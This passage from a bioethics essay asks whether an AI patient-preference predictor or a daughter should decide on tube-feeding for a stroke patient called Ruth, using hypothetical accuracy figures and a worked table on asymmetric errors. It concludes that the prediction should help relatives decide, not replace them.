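Such a system might perform like Park's simulations, which predicted people's survey answers well but their choices about money poorly. People also change their minds, which limits how accurate any predictor could be. In 2014, Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed studies of whether people's preferences about end-of-life care change. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same.

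### The daughter and the model

Suppose Ruth's daughter is right 68 per cent of the time, the average in Shalowitz's review, and a personalised model is right 80 per cent of the time. The second figure is invented and, on the evidence so far, may be optimistic. Suppose also that the only options are the tube or no tube, and that the daughter's mistakes are independent of the model's. In 100 cases like Ruth's, we would expect the following:

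| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter right | 54.4 | 13.6 |
| Daughter wrong | 25.6 | 6.4 |

If the model decides every case instead of the patient's daughter, 12 more patients in 100 get what they would have chosen. The model and the daughter agree in about 61 cases in 100, and when they agree they are right 89 per cent of the time, which is more often than either is right overall. In the other 39 or so, the model is right 65 per cent of the time, so a daughter who overrules it is right about one time in three.

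The mistakes probably aren't independent, since both the daughter and the model rely on what Ruth has said. Depending on how the mistakes overlap, the model could be right in anywhere from 62 to 100 per cent of their disagreements. A hospital would need to know this figure before deciding which prediction to follow, and it can't be calculated from the two accuracy rates.

Accuracy rates also count all mistakes equally. Suppose that 80 patients in 100 would refuse the tube, and that the model reaches its 80 per cent by always predicting refusal. It would be wrong about all 20 patients who wanted to live. If the daughters are right 68 per cent of the time about both kinds of patient, they would let about 6 of those 20 die against their wishes and give about 26 of the other 80 a tube they didn't want. The less accurate daughters would therefore do less harm if letting someone die who wanted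 to live is more than about 1.9 times as bad as tube-feeding someone who would have refused.

That model is crude, and a personalised predictor should do better for unusual patients. But the example shows that before recommending a model that is "80 per cent accurate", one would have to know whom it gets wrong.

### Should the more accurate judge decide?

The best argument for letting accuracy decide is that the decision is about Ruth's body and wishes. If substituted judgement means choosing as she would have chosen, a method that gets this right more often respects her better. The daughter may love Ruth and still choose what she would want for herself. She may also stand to inherit the house, or be unable to face letting her mother die.

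Deciding can harm the daughter too. In 2011 Wendler and Rid reviewed studies of people who had made treatment decisions for somebody else, and found that at least a third of them suffered distress that often lasted months and sometimes years. Many doubted that they had made the right choice. A reliable estimate of what Ruth wanted might spare her daughter some of that distress, but could make it worse if she decided against the estimate.

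When Ruth was choosing whether to sell the house, a forecast couldn't replace her decision, because it was still hers to make. After the stroke, she can't decide. The daughter is also making a prediction, so the model's prediction is now an alternative to hers rather than to Ruth's deliberation. The case for relying on the more accurate one is therefore much stronger than it was with the estate agent.

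Nathaniel Sharadin objected in 2018 that a patient preference predictor relies on bare statistics, as does the case against each prisoner in the yard. The objection is fair against a system that treats Ruth as a typical eighty-year-old widow, but weaker against one that uses her own letters about her mother's last year in a nursing home, which is the sort of evidence her daughter would use.

A more serious difficulty is that Ruth may have cared about who decides. Kelly, Rid and Wendler reviewed surveys on this question in 2012 and found that people commonly wanted to involve their family, receive the treatment they would have chosen, and spare their family a burden. These wishes can conflict. Ruth might prefer an honest mistake by her daughter to a correct prediction by a model. Following the model would then go against her wishes even when it is right about the tube. The model could be used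 to predict this preference too, but sometimes the prediction would be that the patient wouldn't want anyone to consult it.

Ruth may also never have formed any wish about feeding tubes, and it might then be unclear what she would have chosen. Whoever decides has to work out what makes sense for her given what she cared about, and it matters that others can question how they did it. Her son can ask his sister why she thinks their mother would have hated the tube, remind her of something she has forgotten, and hold her responsible if she doesn't listen. If a system gave him only a probability of 0.8, he would have no reasons to examine, but if it also cited the letters behind its estimate, he could dispute how it interpreted them.

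The daughter may notice things the model can't, because its data ends with the stroke. If Ruth relaxes when her daughter plays a certain record and pulls away whenever a nurse touches her face, that bears on what the tube would be like for her. But the daughter may also mistake a reflex for recognition. Cholbi's objection also applies here, since the model would have to read ten years of private messages, some of them about the daughter, and Ruth can no longer say whether she minds.

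When there is good evidence of what Ruth wanted, her daughter should take a well-tested prediction seriously, even if she dislikes where it came from. Ignoring it would put her own part in the decision ahead of her mother's wishes, unless her mother wanted her to have that part. Rid and Wendler proposed their predictor to help relatives decide, not to replace them, and the figures above support using both. If the prediction matches the daughter's own answer, she has more reason to trust that answer, and if it doesn't, she has a reason to go back to the letters and ring her brother.

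Ruth could have made this easier by saying, while she could still speak, whether the company could use her messages and who should make the final decision. She might have asked that her daughter be shown the prediction and then decide. Even if her daughter then made the wrong decision about the tube, she would have done what her mother asked.
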